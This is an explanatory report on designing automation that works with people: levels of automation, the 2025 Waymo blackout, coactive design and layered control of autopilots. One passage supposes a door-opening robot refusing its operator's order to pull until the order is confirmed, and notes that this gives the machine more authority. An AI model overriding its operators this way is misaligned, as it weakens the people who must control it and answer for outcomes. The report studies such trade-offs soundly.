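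The receiver took over the task of finding the ship's position, but it also created a new task, checking that the position still came from the satellites. Officers who took their own bearings did not need this check, because they knew when they could not see a landmark. The receiver is much better than people at finding a position, but comparing them on that task would not have revealed the new one.

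The objection is stronger against Fitts's list than against the 2000 model. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and gave this as a reason to choose levels of automation carefully. They disagree with Dekker and Woods about whether a designer can predict the changes well enough to choose. Perhaps a designer can for a familiar task with a long record, such as holding an altitude. With a new kind of machine, the designer is likely to learn about some of the new tasks only when people fail to do them.

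### The dispute over levels

Some critics want designers to stop using levels altogether. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. This distinction resembles the one between autonomy and authority. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than NASA let them use. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Both errors are mismatches between self-sufficiency and self-directedness, so a single scale cannot represent them.

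They also object that it is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale, that levels suggest work proceeds in sequence when much of it happens at once, and that levels treat very different functions as equivalent. They add that levels capture little of teamwork, which takes more than dividing up duties. They later developed a method for analyzing how people and machines depend on each other, which is part of the case for joint activity.

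The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, sided with them. Its task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the military's real problems, and recommended that the department abandon the debate. It observed that a mission consists of many functions that change as the mission proceeds, and that person and computer can divide each function differently at a given time. This is a strong argument against assigning a level to a whole vehicle. It is weaker against the 2000 model, which already lets a designer assign levels separately, although the designer would have to do so repeatedly as the mission changed.

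David Kaber, an engineer who had worked on taxonomies of levels of automation, raised doubts about the approach. His critique opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on whether research methods were falling behind automated cars and drones, as EE World Online reported in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Responding to him, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence. They worried that models based on how an individual processes information may not describe operators in complex systems, and they wanted research to move from artificial tasks to the problems of real workplaces.

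In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the 2000 model, which he had helped to create. He argued that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. His version centers on a tradeoff. As the degree of automation rises, performance improves and workload falls while the machine works, but people do worse when it fails. If this is right, a designer needs at least a rough measure of how much the machine is doing. This report covers the evidence later, with the question of whether a supervisor can take over in time.

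Kaber also wanted to keep levels of automation. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he called for descriptions of how people actually respond at each level. He used the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering society, as an example. Each level would include a description of what the driver is likely to be doing, such as looking away from the road.

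The critics have the stronger argument about design. At level 6, a person has a limited time to veto an action, but the level does not specify how long, what the person needs to see, or what else the person is doing. Levels remain fairly useful for comparing two versions of the same system. A researcher testing whether requiring approval is safer than allowing a veto needs a name for each arrangement, and Bradshaw and colleagues offer no alternative measure for this comparison.

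### Complete automation

If supervising automation is the problem, a designer can try to remove that task. Many airliner engines already work this way. The pilot moves a lever to request thrust, and a computer controls the fuel flow, adjusting it many times a second. The pilot can reduce thrust or shut the engine down, but has no manual fuel control for correcting what the computer does. In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers also move the surfaces on the wings and tail in response to the pilot's controls. Apart from limited backups on some types, the pilot has no other way to move them.

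When no one can correct the machine in flight, its makers have to show beforehand that it will not need correcting. Aviation authorities generally accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 67 years to fly a billion hours, so nobody can establish the figure by test flights. Engineers argue instead from redundancy. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

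The calculation assumes that the two computers fail independently, but a programming mistake they share can disable both at once. As software grows more complex, it also becomes harder to verify that it will work in all the conditions in which the aircraft may fly. The aviation researcher Charles Billings raised this difficulty in 1997, and *Lessons Lost*, a MITRE paper on aviation automation, quotes him on it.

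Complete automation is easiest to defend in cases like engine control, where engineers can predict the conditions the machine will face and people can still recover if the engineers are wrong. An engine's behavior follows known physics, sensors can measure most of what matters, and no pilot could meter the fuel better by hand. If a controller fails anyway, a twin-engine airliner can land on the other engine.

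Flight controls meet the last condition less well, since an aircraft has no spare wing, and manufacturers have disagreed about how much authority the computers should have. Young et al. contrast the "hard protection" on the Airbus A320 and A340, which can override the pilot to prevent an error, with the "soft protection" on the Boeing 777, which cannot. All three aircraft are fly-by-wire, so putting a computer between the pilot and the wing does not determine which of them prevails when they disagree. Hard protection can prevent pilot mistakes that soft protection would allow, but it is only as good as the sensors it relies on.

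Bradshaw and colleagues point out that even a thermostat can seem autonomous until it drifts out of calibration, because its task is so narrow. They think self-sufficiency always depends on the situation, and they reject the idea that full autonomy would end the need for people and machines to work together.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

A city street is much harder to specify in advance than the inside of an engine. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis on city streets. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across the city.

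Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally request a "confirmation check" before proceeding. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the outage caused a concentrated spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. The post does not identify who answers the requests. A press report carried by LexisNexis mentions a team of human "fleet response" agents. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the delays on a surge in requests for remote assistance, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

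Waymo emphasizes that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. SFCTA counts over 1,500 cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. At least three hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had started the outage. Both accounts can be accurate, because a system that handles most intersections can still fail badly if the requests from the rest all arrive together.

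To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, the cars send 10 a minute and hardly wait. In a blackout they send 60, and the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction, even though each car is behaving as cautiously as it did the day before. The real numbers are unknown, since Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars.

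These cars had no driver, but people still did some of the work. Waymo had moved part of it to remote staff, and when they could not keep up, the city's emergency crews took on some of it, removing at least two of the cars themselves. City officials objected that this was not their job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged the point.

Waymo's main technical remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. In the invented example, cars that asked half as often would send 30 requests a minute, and no backlog would form. But a car that asks less often makes more decisions that nobody else checks before it moves. The remedy shifts work from remote staff to the car, so safety depends somewhat less on supervision and more on proof that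 the car can decide well by itself. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be derelict if, after a badly handled blackout, they did not require some proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

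## The view that machines must be designed for joint activity

When a Waymo car requests a confirmation check at a dark junction, a remote worker supplies one judgment while the car continues to track the traffic and drive. Advocates of joint activity think much of the work people do with capable machines is shared in this way. They therefore worry less about which tasks to give the machine and more about how people and the machine will coordinate on a shared task. They regard the ability to coordinate as a capability that engineers have to build into the machine from the start, like steering.

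### The computer consultant

Woods made an early version of the argument in *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article in *AI Magazine*. He describes a hypothetical computer consultant, similar to some expert systems of the time. The user starts a session, enters the data the program requests, and accepts or rejects the solution it recommends. The designers have focused mostly on making the program's recommendations usually correct. The user is left to collect the data the program can't and to catch its bad answers.

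Woods thought that catching bad answers was harder than designers assumed. The user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the machine's answer. A user who would face serious consequences for wrongly overruling the machine may accept every answer, while another may find reasons to reject every one. Woods quotes a description of circuit-design software that lays out a whole circuit itself but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish the job doesn't know why the program put the parts where it did, and must rethink the problem from the beginning.

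Woods preferred to treat the machine's output as evidence for a person's decision. He drew on models in which an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a person decides whether to believe it. In these models, the alarm's value falls quickly if the monitor is biased toward reporting a fault, even if it is sensitive.

For example, suppose a real fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks. A monitor that catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks will produce about 11 alarms per 1,000 checks, one of them real. With a lower threshold, the same monitor might catch 99.9% of faults but give a false alarm on 5% of the other checks, producing about 51 alarms, still with only one real fault. The monitor would miss fewer faults, but a person who has to investigate 51 alarms to find one fault may start ignoring them, and the person and monitor together could do worse than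 before.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned this criticism into two requirements, observability and directability, and said that designers must build in both from the beginning. The circuit-design program lacks both, because the engineer can't see the reasons for its layout and can't redirect it halfway through. Christoffersen and Woods also argued that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people work around uncommunicative machines.

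### Ten challenges

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) expanded the two requirements into a longer list. They began with how people coordinate and asked what a machine would need to take part. Their ten challenges overlap, and most concern five abilities.

People who work together agree, usually without saying so, to pursue shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact. Anyone who intends to drop out has to signal it. A driver rushing someone to the hospital, for example, might turn on the emergency blinkers to show other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect. A machine should at least warn people before it becomes unable to do its part. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 gave no such warning when it reached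 the limit of its correction. The machine also needs some model of the people it works with, including whether they are having trouble.

**Being predictable.** People can plan their own actions only if they can anticipate the machine's. Klein and colleagues point out that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. If adaptive automation keeps adjusting to its operator's working style, the operator may become reluctant to adjust to it.

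To let people direct a machine, Klein and colleagues recommend policies, meaning limits on the machine's behavior that people can change while it is running, without rewriting its code. An operator can forbid the machine to act in conditions where they distrust it, but someone must first recognize that those conditions have arisen.

**Signaling status and reading signals.** A machine should make its targets, changes and upcoming actions obvious. It should also interpret signals from people and help direct their attention. Klein and colleagues observed an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander had to phone a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the technology did not indicate whether he had.

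When the situation changes, people and machines may need to negotiate new goals. A conventional planning program takes a set of goals and produces a complete plan. Klein and colleagues wanted plans to stay provisional so that people and machines could revise them partway through.

The last challenge is to limit the time and energy that all this signaling and checking takes. Klein and colleagues thought good interface design was only part of the answer, because the machine must also conform to its operators' needs. They thought that no automation then available or in prospect could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make, and that future machines might be team members only in the way that a young child or a novice can be. They were writing long before software could hold an open-ended conversation, but a machine that converses well may still fail to signal that it is approaching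 its limits.

The case for the ten challenges is an analogy with human teams, supported by examples of failed coordination. The challenges describe what a good machine would do but give engineers no way to decide what to build.

### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) tried to supply that method with coactive design. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, they proposed it as an alternative to levels of autonomy, which several of them also criticized elsewhere. They reworked a version of level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale by listing what each side needs from the other, which the level alone does not specify. To approve the computer's choice, for instance, the person needs to know its reasoning and level of confidence. The computer needs the person's approval and any constraints on the activity.

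They also distinguish hard from soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when one party cannot do the work without the other, as when a robot can't lift a load alone. It is soft when help is optional but useful, such as a warning or a message that someone is running late. They suspect, from experience rather than measurement, that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft interdependence.

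Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) set out the full method in *Coactive Design*. The designer breaks the activity into steps and lists the capacities each step requires, such as knowledge, skills, sensing or time. The designer then rates how well each party could do the step alone and whether the other could help. Each form of help the designer decides to support leads to requirements for observability, directability and *predictability*. Predictability means that others can reasonably rely on a party's actions when planning their own.

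For example, a robot from earlier research by Terry Fong could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable. A person could help only if they could see the obstacle (observability), knew that the robot would ask before proceeding (predictability), and could change what the robot did by answering (directability). The robot sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If no answer came in time, it decided for itself.

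After choosing a mechanism, the designer has to go through the table again, because a change that helps with one step can remove someone's ability to help with another.

### A robot opens a door

Suppose a humanoid robot has to open a door by its lever handle. Its operator is in another building, and signals take half a second to travel between them. The ratings below are invented.

| Step | Capacity needed | Robot alone | Operator's help | What the design must provide |
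|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Recognize it in the camera image | Cannot do it | Essential | Operator sees the image and can mark the handle |
| Walk to the door | Keep its balance | Reliable | None, because of the delay | Walking software that needs no help |
| Grasp the handle | Place the hand accurately | Usually succeeds | Improves reliability | Operator sees the planned hand position and can move it |
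| Check the grasp | Tell a firm grasp from a near miss | Cannot do it | Essential | Robot stops and waits; operator can view the hand from any side and correct it |
| Open the door | Press the lever and follow the door's swing | Usually succeeds | Improves reliability | Operator sees the planned movement and can change it |

Checking the grasp involves all three kinds of requirement. The operator needs a view that the hand does not block, needs to know that the robot will always stop at this point, and needs to be able to correct the hand before the robot continues.

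The robot's algorithm must change to handle the operator's correction. Suppose the robot opens doors by replaying the hand positions recorded during one successful attempt. In the recording, the hand closes on the lever 100 centimeters above the floor and presses it down to 92. On a new door, the lever is at 96 centimeters, so the hand closes just above it. The operator sees the miss and lowers the hand to 96. If the robot then resumes the recording, it presses down to 92. The lever moves 4 centimeters instead of 8, and the latch may not open.

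A button for adjusting the hand would not solve this problem, because the rest of the plan would stay the same. The programmers have to store each movement in relation to the handle and have the robot recalculate the remaining steps after a correction. The robot would then press down 8 centimeters from the new position, to 88. They also have to make the robot stop and wait after the grasp. Both are architecture changes, because the robot computes something new and control passes to the operator at a new point. Giving the operator a view of the hand is an interface change, but it would be of little use without the other two.

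### What the robotics competitions showed

The developers of coactive design had to make a similar change themselves. In 2013, they competed in the Virtual Robotics Challenge as part of a team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida. DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran the competition using simulated humanoid robots. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Johnson and colleagues report that the team first used a recorded script to automate grasping and lifting the hose. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the script did not let the operator verify it either.

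The team then had the script play one step at a time, with a preview of the next action. This improved observability and predictability. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but could respond only by aborting the attempt and writing a new script. The team judged this inadequate, and in the final version it added directability by also letting the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

During the competition, the team used an average of ten scripts in each of its five attempts at the hose task. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts about nine times per attempt to check the robot's work and made about seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. Operators gave 99% of their arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, which was much easier than controlling each joint. But three of the five attempts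 would have failed without joint-by-joint control for the remaining 1%.

Twenty-six teams qualified, and IHMC won with 52 of a possible 60 points. The runner-up scored 39. DARPA had restricted communication with the robot to encourage more autonomous designs, but IHMC accepted a lower score for data use so that the robot and operator could work together more closely. It still scored 95 on that measure, close to the highest score among the top nine teams, which was 99.

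This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the method's inventors, and nobody entered the same robot designed without the method. IHMC's programmers may simply have been better. The team also worked hard on reliable walking, where the operator could do little to help. That work probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since IHMC's robot and the runner-up's each fell 12 times. The equal number of falls is consistent with the team's claim that it won by recovering from failures rather than avoiding them.

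Physical robots competed in the later rounds, which ended in 2015. Boston Engineering (2022), drawing on observations of operators and robots in those rounds, reports that success depended on high levels of technique and training, simulating actions beforehand, and combining data from several sensors. Skilled operators may therefore account for part of any team's result. IHMC's report on its work from 2012 to 2016 describes efforts to make the robot more autonomous in its tasks and its walking more robust, so IHMC did not treat cooperation as a substitute for autonomy.

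The main drawback of this approach is how much of the operator's attention it requires. At the Virtual Robotics Challenge, an operator could attend to one robot for up to half an hour. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote staff had to answer many cars at once. An interdependence table for a single car could show that a remote worker can help at a dark junction without showing that hundreds of cars may need that help at the same time. Designers could include this in the analysis, because the method treats time as one of the capacities a task requires. They would then have to decide what a car should do if no one answers.

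### Fourteen heuristics

Coactive design requires a separate analysis of each system. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer a more general checklist of fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, for designing and evaluating machines that work with people. They group the heuristics under five functions that people and machines need to perform together.

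| Function | What it involves | Number | Example of a heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event detection | Noticing important changes | 2 | Make signals easy to identify and tell apart, even on a crowded display |
| Sensemaking | Working out what the changes mean | 2 | Show current data alongside past values and expectations |
| Adaptability | Adjusting as conditions change | 3 | Let users take full control |
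| Perspective-shifting | Moving between different views | 2 | Show the big picture and the details together |
| Coordination | Working toward a common goal | 5 | Show the current mode and what will cause it to change |

One of their sensemaking examples is a marathon runner in the hospital whose resting heart rate is low enough to keep setting off an alarm. If the display also shows the patient's normal heart rate, the staff can see that the alarm's threshold is wrong for this patient, even though the alarm itself has not changed.

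Jalaeian and colleagues drew up a preliminary list of requirements from 120 articles in fields including display design, psychology and computer science. Eight practitioners used the list to evaluate five designs, and the researchers then revised it. Thirteen other practitioners each used the new version to evaluate two technologies. They rated on a five-point scale how well each technology followed each heuristic in the list, explained their ratings and commented on the wording. The researchers used this feedback to revise the list again.

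This process can show whether designers understand and can apply the heuristics. It did not measure whether machines that follow the heuristics lead to fewer errors or better decisions, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for empirical evaluation in practice. Two of the heuristics recommend explaining the machine's decisions, one in general and one for the current situation. Woods (2025), in the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarizes a study in which an AI system's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machine. The study shows that a sensible recommendation can fail to help, though one study does not refute either heuristic.

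Ten of the fourteen one-sentence summaries begin with the word "Displays". Advocates of better interfaces would accept much of this advice, and the heuristic about modes closely resembles items on Mumaw's list. But letting users take full control is about authority and may require a different machine. The joint activity school therefore addresses both interface and architecture. Unlike the interface school, it will also change the machine's behavior if a display cannot support the coordination it wants.

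One heuristic asks designers to keep the machine no more assertive than necessary and ranks assertiveness on a seven-degree scale, from lowest to highest: the machine does nothing, displays, highlights, recommends, interrupts the user's work, stops it, or takes over. This looks rather like the scales of automation that others in the school rejected. It avoids some of their objections because it covers only how strongly a machine intervenes, but it suggests that designers still find an ordered list useful.

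### "What's next" diagrams

Several of the heuristics require people to anticipate what the machine will do. This is harder when several machines act at once, because their combined behavior may be unpredictable even if each machine is predictable on its own. In his 2025 slides, Woods recommends *what's next diagrams*, which show what each software agent will do next, given the other events and activities under way.

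For example, suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute and has 1,000 feet to go. If the autopilot switches to Capture 300 feet below the target altitude, the switch will happen in 28 seconds. The automatic throttle will then reduce thrust, and the flight management computer may be due to slow the aircraft for a speed limit a few seconds later. A "what's next" diagram could show these changes on a shared timeline, along with a radio call the crew expects to make. The pilots would see that these events were close together and could make the call early.

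Mumaw's interpreter display also shows what comes next, but only for the autoflight system. A what's next diagram covers a network of people and machines, so each machine has to supply its next action and the condition that will trigger it. A machine that cannot predict its own next action would need new software, so the diagram is partly a change to the architecture. Woods describes it as a combination of representation and computation. He says that custom examples exist but that tools for building the diagrams on a large scale do not yet exist. He lists the diagrams among several promising developments, along with ways to preserve *capacity for maneuver*, a system's remaining reserve for responding to further demands.

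### Is a machine a teammate?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the comparison with a human team. He argues that computers are not people and that calling them teammates, partners or collaborators misleads designers. Designers may then try to imitate human conversation and behavior instead of exploiting what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases, using sensors that exceed human senses and filling large displays with information. He argues that the comparison also blurs responsibility, because a machine cannot share the blame for a mistake as a human teammate can, so its designers and users have to answer for what it does.

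Shneiderman prefers to think of machines as powerful tools under human control, but he does not want less automation. In his view, a design can have a high degree of both automation and human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture and the moment. He and the critics of levels of automation therefore agree that a single scale from human control to machine autonomy is misleading.

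Klein and colleagues had already accepted part of his objection in their ten challenges. They warned that people often predict their teammates by imagining how they themselves would think, which does not usually work with machines. A machine that seems more like a colleague could encourage that mistake. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) argued for "teaming intelligence" shortly before Shneiderman's best-known articles on the subject. They describe it as an approach to deciding which capabilities AI systems need and how to build them so that they work well with others. On this account, engineers can derive requirements from teamwork without making a machine seem human.

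The door-opening robot supports this reply. It needs to stop after the grasp, show its next movement and recalculate after a correction, and a designer could identify those requirements while thinking of it as a tool. Shneiderman's objection is stronger against the challenge of negotiating goals. Suppose the operator orders the robot to pull, but a force sensor in its hand indicates that the grasp has slipped. A designer who thinks of the robot as a tool might have it display the reading and obey, while one who thinks of it as a teammate might have it refuse until the operator confirms the order. Refusing would prevent some accidents, but it would also give the robot more authority, and the sensor might be wrong.

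The two sides are closer on responsibility than their vocabulary suggests. Jalaeian and colleagues hold that people are always responsible for the outcome, even while the automation is in control, and conclude that users must be able to take over fully. Calling the machine a tool makes that responsibility clearer but does not give the user the time or information to exercise it, which was Woods's complaint about the computer consultant in 1985.

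## The view that control must be layered because machines will be wrong

When the robot and its operator disagree about whether to pull, either may be wrong. Advocates of layered control start from cases like this. They expect every part of a system to act on a false picture of the world at some point, and they want other parts to be able to catch the error before it does much harm.

### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

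Sidney Dekker and David Woods set out the argument in 2024, in the same journal as the exchange over automation failure. They begin with Wiener's literal-minded machine and argue that its model of the world will inevitably fail to match reality at times because the world changes. Mismatches can come from false sensor readings or from hidden dependencies between pieces of software. Dekker and Woods attribute mistaken radiation doses, infusion pump medication errors and runaway stock trading to such dependencies.

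They then argue that a machine's errors do more harm when it has more authority. If the altimeter reads a thousand feet too high, a device that only recommends leveling off has no effect until a pilot agrees. An autopilot levels the aircraft at the wrong height by itself, and one that could also overpower the pilot would hold it there. Dekker and Woods call automation *strong* when it has this kind of authority. The authority often comes from the manufacturer. A pilot selects an autopilot mode, but the systems that keep an aircraft within its safe limits can take over without anyone on board requesting it.

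When a machine is wrong, someone else has to catch the error. This is harder when the automation is *silent* and *difficult to direct*, Dekker and Woods's terms for low observability and low directability. They want the supervisor to be able to redirect the machine before resorting to manual control, because manual control gets harder, and may become impossible, as the machine takes on more of the work.

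They conclude that anyone deploying such automation should treat its misbehavior as a top-level failure mode in risk analysis, testing and safety assurance, and should design the architecture to contain it. For the autopilot with the bad altimeter, engineers would plan for the autopilot stopping, but also for it continuing to fly with full authority on a false altitude. They would work out who could notice the error, how soon, and what that person could still do. A second altimeter on the other side of the cockpit could reveal it. An air traffic controller might not see it, because the altitude on the controller's screen normally comes from the aircraft's own equipment.

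Dekker and Woods complain that organizations usually treat each accident as an isolated design flaw with a standard fix, such as a second sensor. People also tend to count only the software as "the automation" and leave out the sensors and alerts, which lets them maintain that the automation did not fail.

The premise that mismatches are inevitable is convincing for aircraft, cars and trading systems, which meet conditions nobody planned for. It does not establish how often mismatches will occur or how much they will matter. An error that occurs once in a million flights would occur about every ten days in a fleet making 100,000 flights a day, but probably never in the life of a single aircraft. The argument is therefore strongest for powerful machines that operate in large numbers in an open environment.

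The two parts of the conclusion also need different support. Analyzing the failure is easy to justify because an analysis costs little compared with a crash. Changing the architecture is justified only if the new one would contain such errors at an acceptable cost. Dekker and Woods hold that the long-term risks outweigh the short-term cost, and they point to the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital and the 346 deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes. Both examples are disasters, so they cannot show what the precautions would be worth across all the systems that would have to adopt them. Dekker and Woods rely on theory and a small amount of engineering research for the claim that layering works.

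### Doyle's Catch and graceful extensibility

In 2016, Woods described one reason designers are overconfident, which he named *Doyle's Catch* after the control engineer John Doyle. Modern simulation and prototyping tools make it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are idealized enough. Real conditions are much less tidy, and a system must be robust enough to handle them. For example, an automatic landing system might land perfectly in 10,000 simulated approaches with working sensors, but those runs would not show what it does when a sensor fails.

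Doyle's Catch is a warning drawn from experience, not a proven theorem. It is a good reason to distrust a demonstration, but engineers can narrow the gap between demonstration and real use by simulating more of what goes wrong.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) presents a broader theory of how systems behave at the limits of what they can handle. *Brittleness* is a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past those limits. *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch when a surprise challenges them. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 was brittle because it held the aircraft straight until it reached its limit and then could do no more. A hospital emergency department that calls in extra staff before its last bed fills is more extensible.

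The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change continues. From these assumptions, Woods derives ten "proto-theorems" about managing the risk of *saturation* (running out of capacity to respond), about networks of units that adapt to one another, and about getting around constraints. He applied the theory to automation in a lecture to control engineers, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*. He complained that people have long played down brittleness on the grounds that the next advance in AI or control theory would remove it. He cited the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and the collapse of the Texas energy supply as evidence that brittle systems still exist.

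Woods suggested that the proto-theorems need further empirical testing, and they are not theorems in the mathematical sense. Terms such as "surprise" and "capacity" are applied to cells, hospitals and airlines, and no single measurement works for all of them. It is reasonable to infer from finite resources that every autopilot has some limit, but an engineer would need evidence about a particular autopilot to conclude that it needs a particular kind of supervisor.

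Dekker and Woods also write that research has found hard limits on how robust a machine with high authority can be. Control theory does contain proved limits, though they are much narrower than this. One of the oldest is Bode's sensitivity integral. It applies to a linear feedback loop whose parts are stable on their own and respond weakly to very rapid changes. Let S(ω) be the factor by which the feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that a value of 0.5 means the feedback halves it. Then, over all frequencies from zero upward:

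∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

Any linear autopilot that meets the theorem's conditions and halves the effect of gusts over one band of frequencies must therefore amplify gusts at others. It might double their effect over an equally wide band, or increase it by about 15% over a band five times as wide. But the theorem does not apply to false altimeter readings, and it does not imply that adding a supervisor would help.

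### Fast layers and slow layers

Nakahira and colleagues (2021) draw a more direct argument for layering from the study of human movement in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*. Biological components trade speed against accuracy. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) explains that a body can get around this trade-off by combining a fast, less accurate layer of control with a slow, more accurate one, which makes the whole system both fast and accurate.

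A cyclist on a rough trail can illustrate the idea with invented numbers. The cyclist sees a bend well ahead and has to move the bike 100 centimeters to one side to follow it. A hidden bump then pushes the bike sideways at 20 centimeters a second until the cyclist reacts. Reflexes take 0.1 seconds and have an error of 10% of the distance moved, while deliberate steering takes 1 second and has an error of 1%.

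| How the cyclist steers | Error on the bend | Error from the bump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes only | 10 cm | 2 cm | 12 cm |
| Deliberate steering only | 1 cm | 20 cm | 21 cm |
| Deliberate steering for the bend, reflexes for the bump | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm |

(The table leaves out the small error in correcting for the bump itself.)

If a disturbance arrives without warning and moves the bike at speed *d*, a controller that reacts after a delay *T* cannot prevent an error of *d × T*, however accurate it is. Combining layers helps only if they really differ in speed and accuracy, the task contains work that suits each of them, and something sends each piece of work to the right layer. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* similarly argues that diverse components make good performance possible, but that achieving it requires a suitable architecture.

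The result applies to a pilot and an autopilot only by analogy. The autopilot reacts quickly, like a reflex, and the pilot can take a slower, broader view. But the cyclist's reflexes are merely imprecise. If the cyclist saw a bend that was not there, two layers would not help, because both depend on the same eyes. A literal-minded machine has the same problem when its input is wrong. The result supports combining fast and slow controllers, but the slow one will notice that the fast one is acting on false information only if it has another source.

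### Measuring an autopilot's reserve

Engineers have turned one of Woods's ideas, capacity for maneuver, into a number that an aircraft can compute. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019) argue that the pilot should become involved while the aircraft still has some control in reserve. They object that current autopilots disengage when they become ineffective, which can cause a *bumpy transfer of control*, a late and abrupt handover that leaves the pilot little time to deal with a worsening situation.

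An actuator, such as the device that moves the elevator on an aircraft's tail, can move only so far. Once it saturates, a larger command has no further effect. Eraslan and colleagues measure capacity for maneuver as the distance from that limit:

reserve = 1 − |*u*| / *u*max

Here *u* is the actuator's current position, measured from neutral, and *u*max is the furthest it can go. The reserve is 1 at neutral and 0 at saturation. *Loss of effectiveness* represents damage as a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the effect of every movement. With a factor of 0.3, each degree of elevator movement has only 30% of its usual effect.

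In an example with illustrative numbers, an aircraft's elevator can move 20 degrees and needs 5 to carry out the current command, which leaves 15 in reserve. If damage cuts the elevator's effectiveness to 30%, it needs 5 / 0.3 = 16.7 degrees for the same effect, and the reserve falls to 3.3. The aircraft still follows the autopilot's commands, so a pilot who checks only the flight path sees nothing wrong. Halving the command, perhaps by accepting a gentler climb, reduces the elevator movement to 8.3 degrees and raises the reserve to 11.7.

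The extra reserve matters if the damage gets worse:

| Effectiveness | Degrees needed, full command | Reserve | Degrees needed, half command | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 30% | 16.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 25.0 | None | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 15% | 33.3 | None | 16.7 | 3.3 |

At 20% effectiveness, the full command requires 5 degrees more deflection than the elevator can provide. The autopilot can still carry out half the command at 15% effectiveness.

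Eraslan and colleagues tested two ways to use this information. In one, the pilot takes over from the autopilot. In the other, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot decides how much performance it should give up.

### Taking over early

The simplest rule would be for the pilot to take over when the reserve falls below a threshold, such as 5 degrees in the example. Eraslan and colleagues use a trigger based on how fast the reserve is changing:

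*F* = (rate of change of reserve − normal average) / (3 × normal standard deviation)

The pilot takes over when a smoothed version of *F* reaches 1 or −1, meaning the reserve is changing at a rate three standard deviations from normal. This rule detects sudden damage quickly but could miss a slow loss like the one on Norman's leaking airliner, where the autopilot gradually used up its wheel travel. A designer would probably also want a threshold on the reserve itself, so that slow losses are caught too.

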